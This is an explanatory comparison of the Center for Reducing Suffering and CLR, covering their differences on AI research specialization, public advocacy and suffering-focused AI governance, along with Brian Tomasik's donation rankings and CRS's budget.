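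The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and CLR do disagree about how far to specialize. The *Strategic plan* describes CRS as agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI, because nobody knows whether, when or in what form such AI will emerge. CRS wants to avoid a narrow focus on particular scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by one system, and to leave future suffering reducers better prepared. CLR has put most of its research into experiments on current models. That research will have been relevant and well timed if language models lead to the systems that shape the future, but if they don't, CLR will have lost more than CRS by specializing.

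The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is cautious partly for psychological reasons. Its *About us* page cites a study in which people chose between two hypotheses and then reasoned as if the less likely one were impossible, although they had agreed it deserved some weight. CRS fears that people working to reduce suffering will do the same with the view of AI they favour. The warning is sensible, but a small organisation that tries to account for every possibility may make little progress on any of them.

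The other real disagreement is about public advocacy. In 2019 EAF, then CLR's parent, chose to do less of it and encouraged others to do the same. CRS, by contrast, openly tries to persuade people that suffering deserves more weight, and suffering-focused ethics is one of its three research areas, along with s-risks and setting priorities.

CRS has since moved closer to AI policy. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, it proposed a field in which researchers would check whether existing ideas, such as international agreements and better monitoring of AI systems, also reduce suffering, and change those that don't. The field would cover animals and warfare as well as alignment, and researchers would rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

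In a note of 27 June 2022 at the top of his old donation recommendations, Tomasik ranked CRS first and CLR a close second for reducing suffering in the long run. He thought both did important work but that CRS needed the money more, so the ranking is little evidence of whether he preferred its views on AI. CRS was still small three years later, when it reported that its yearly budget had usually been about $125,000 and that it needed at least another $150,000 to pay for its recent growth (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

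Tomasik planned to leave his own savings to animal welfare charities rather than to either center. His favourite at the time was the Humane Slaughter Association. He wrote that work on the far future can feel very abstract, and that it is hard to know whether it does more good than harm.
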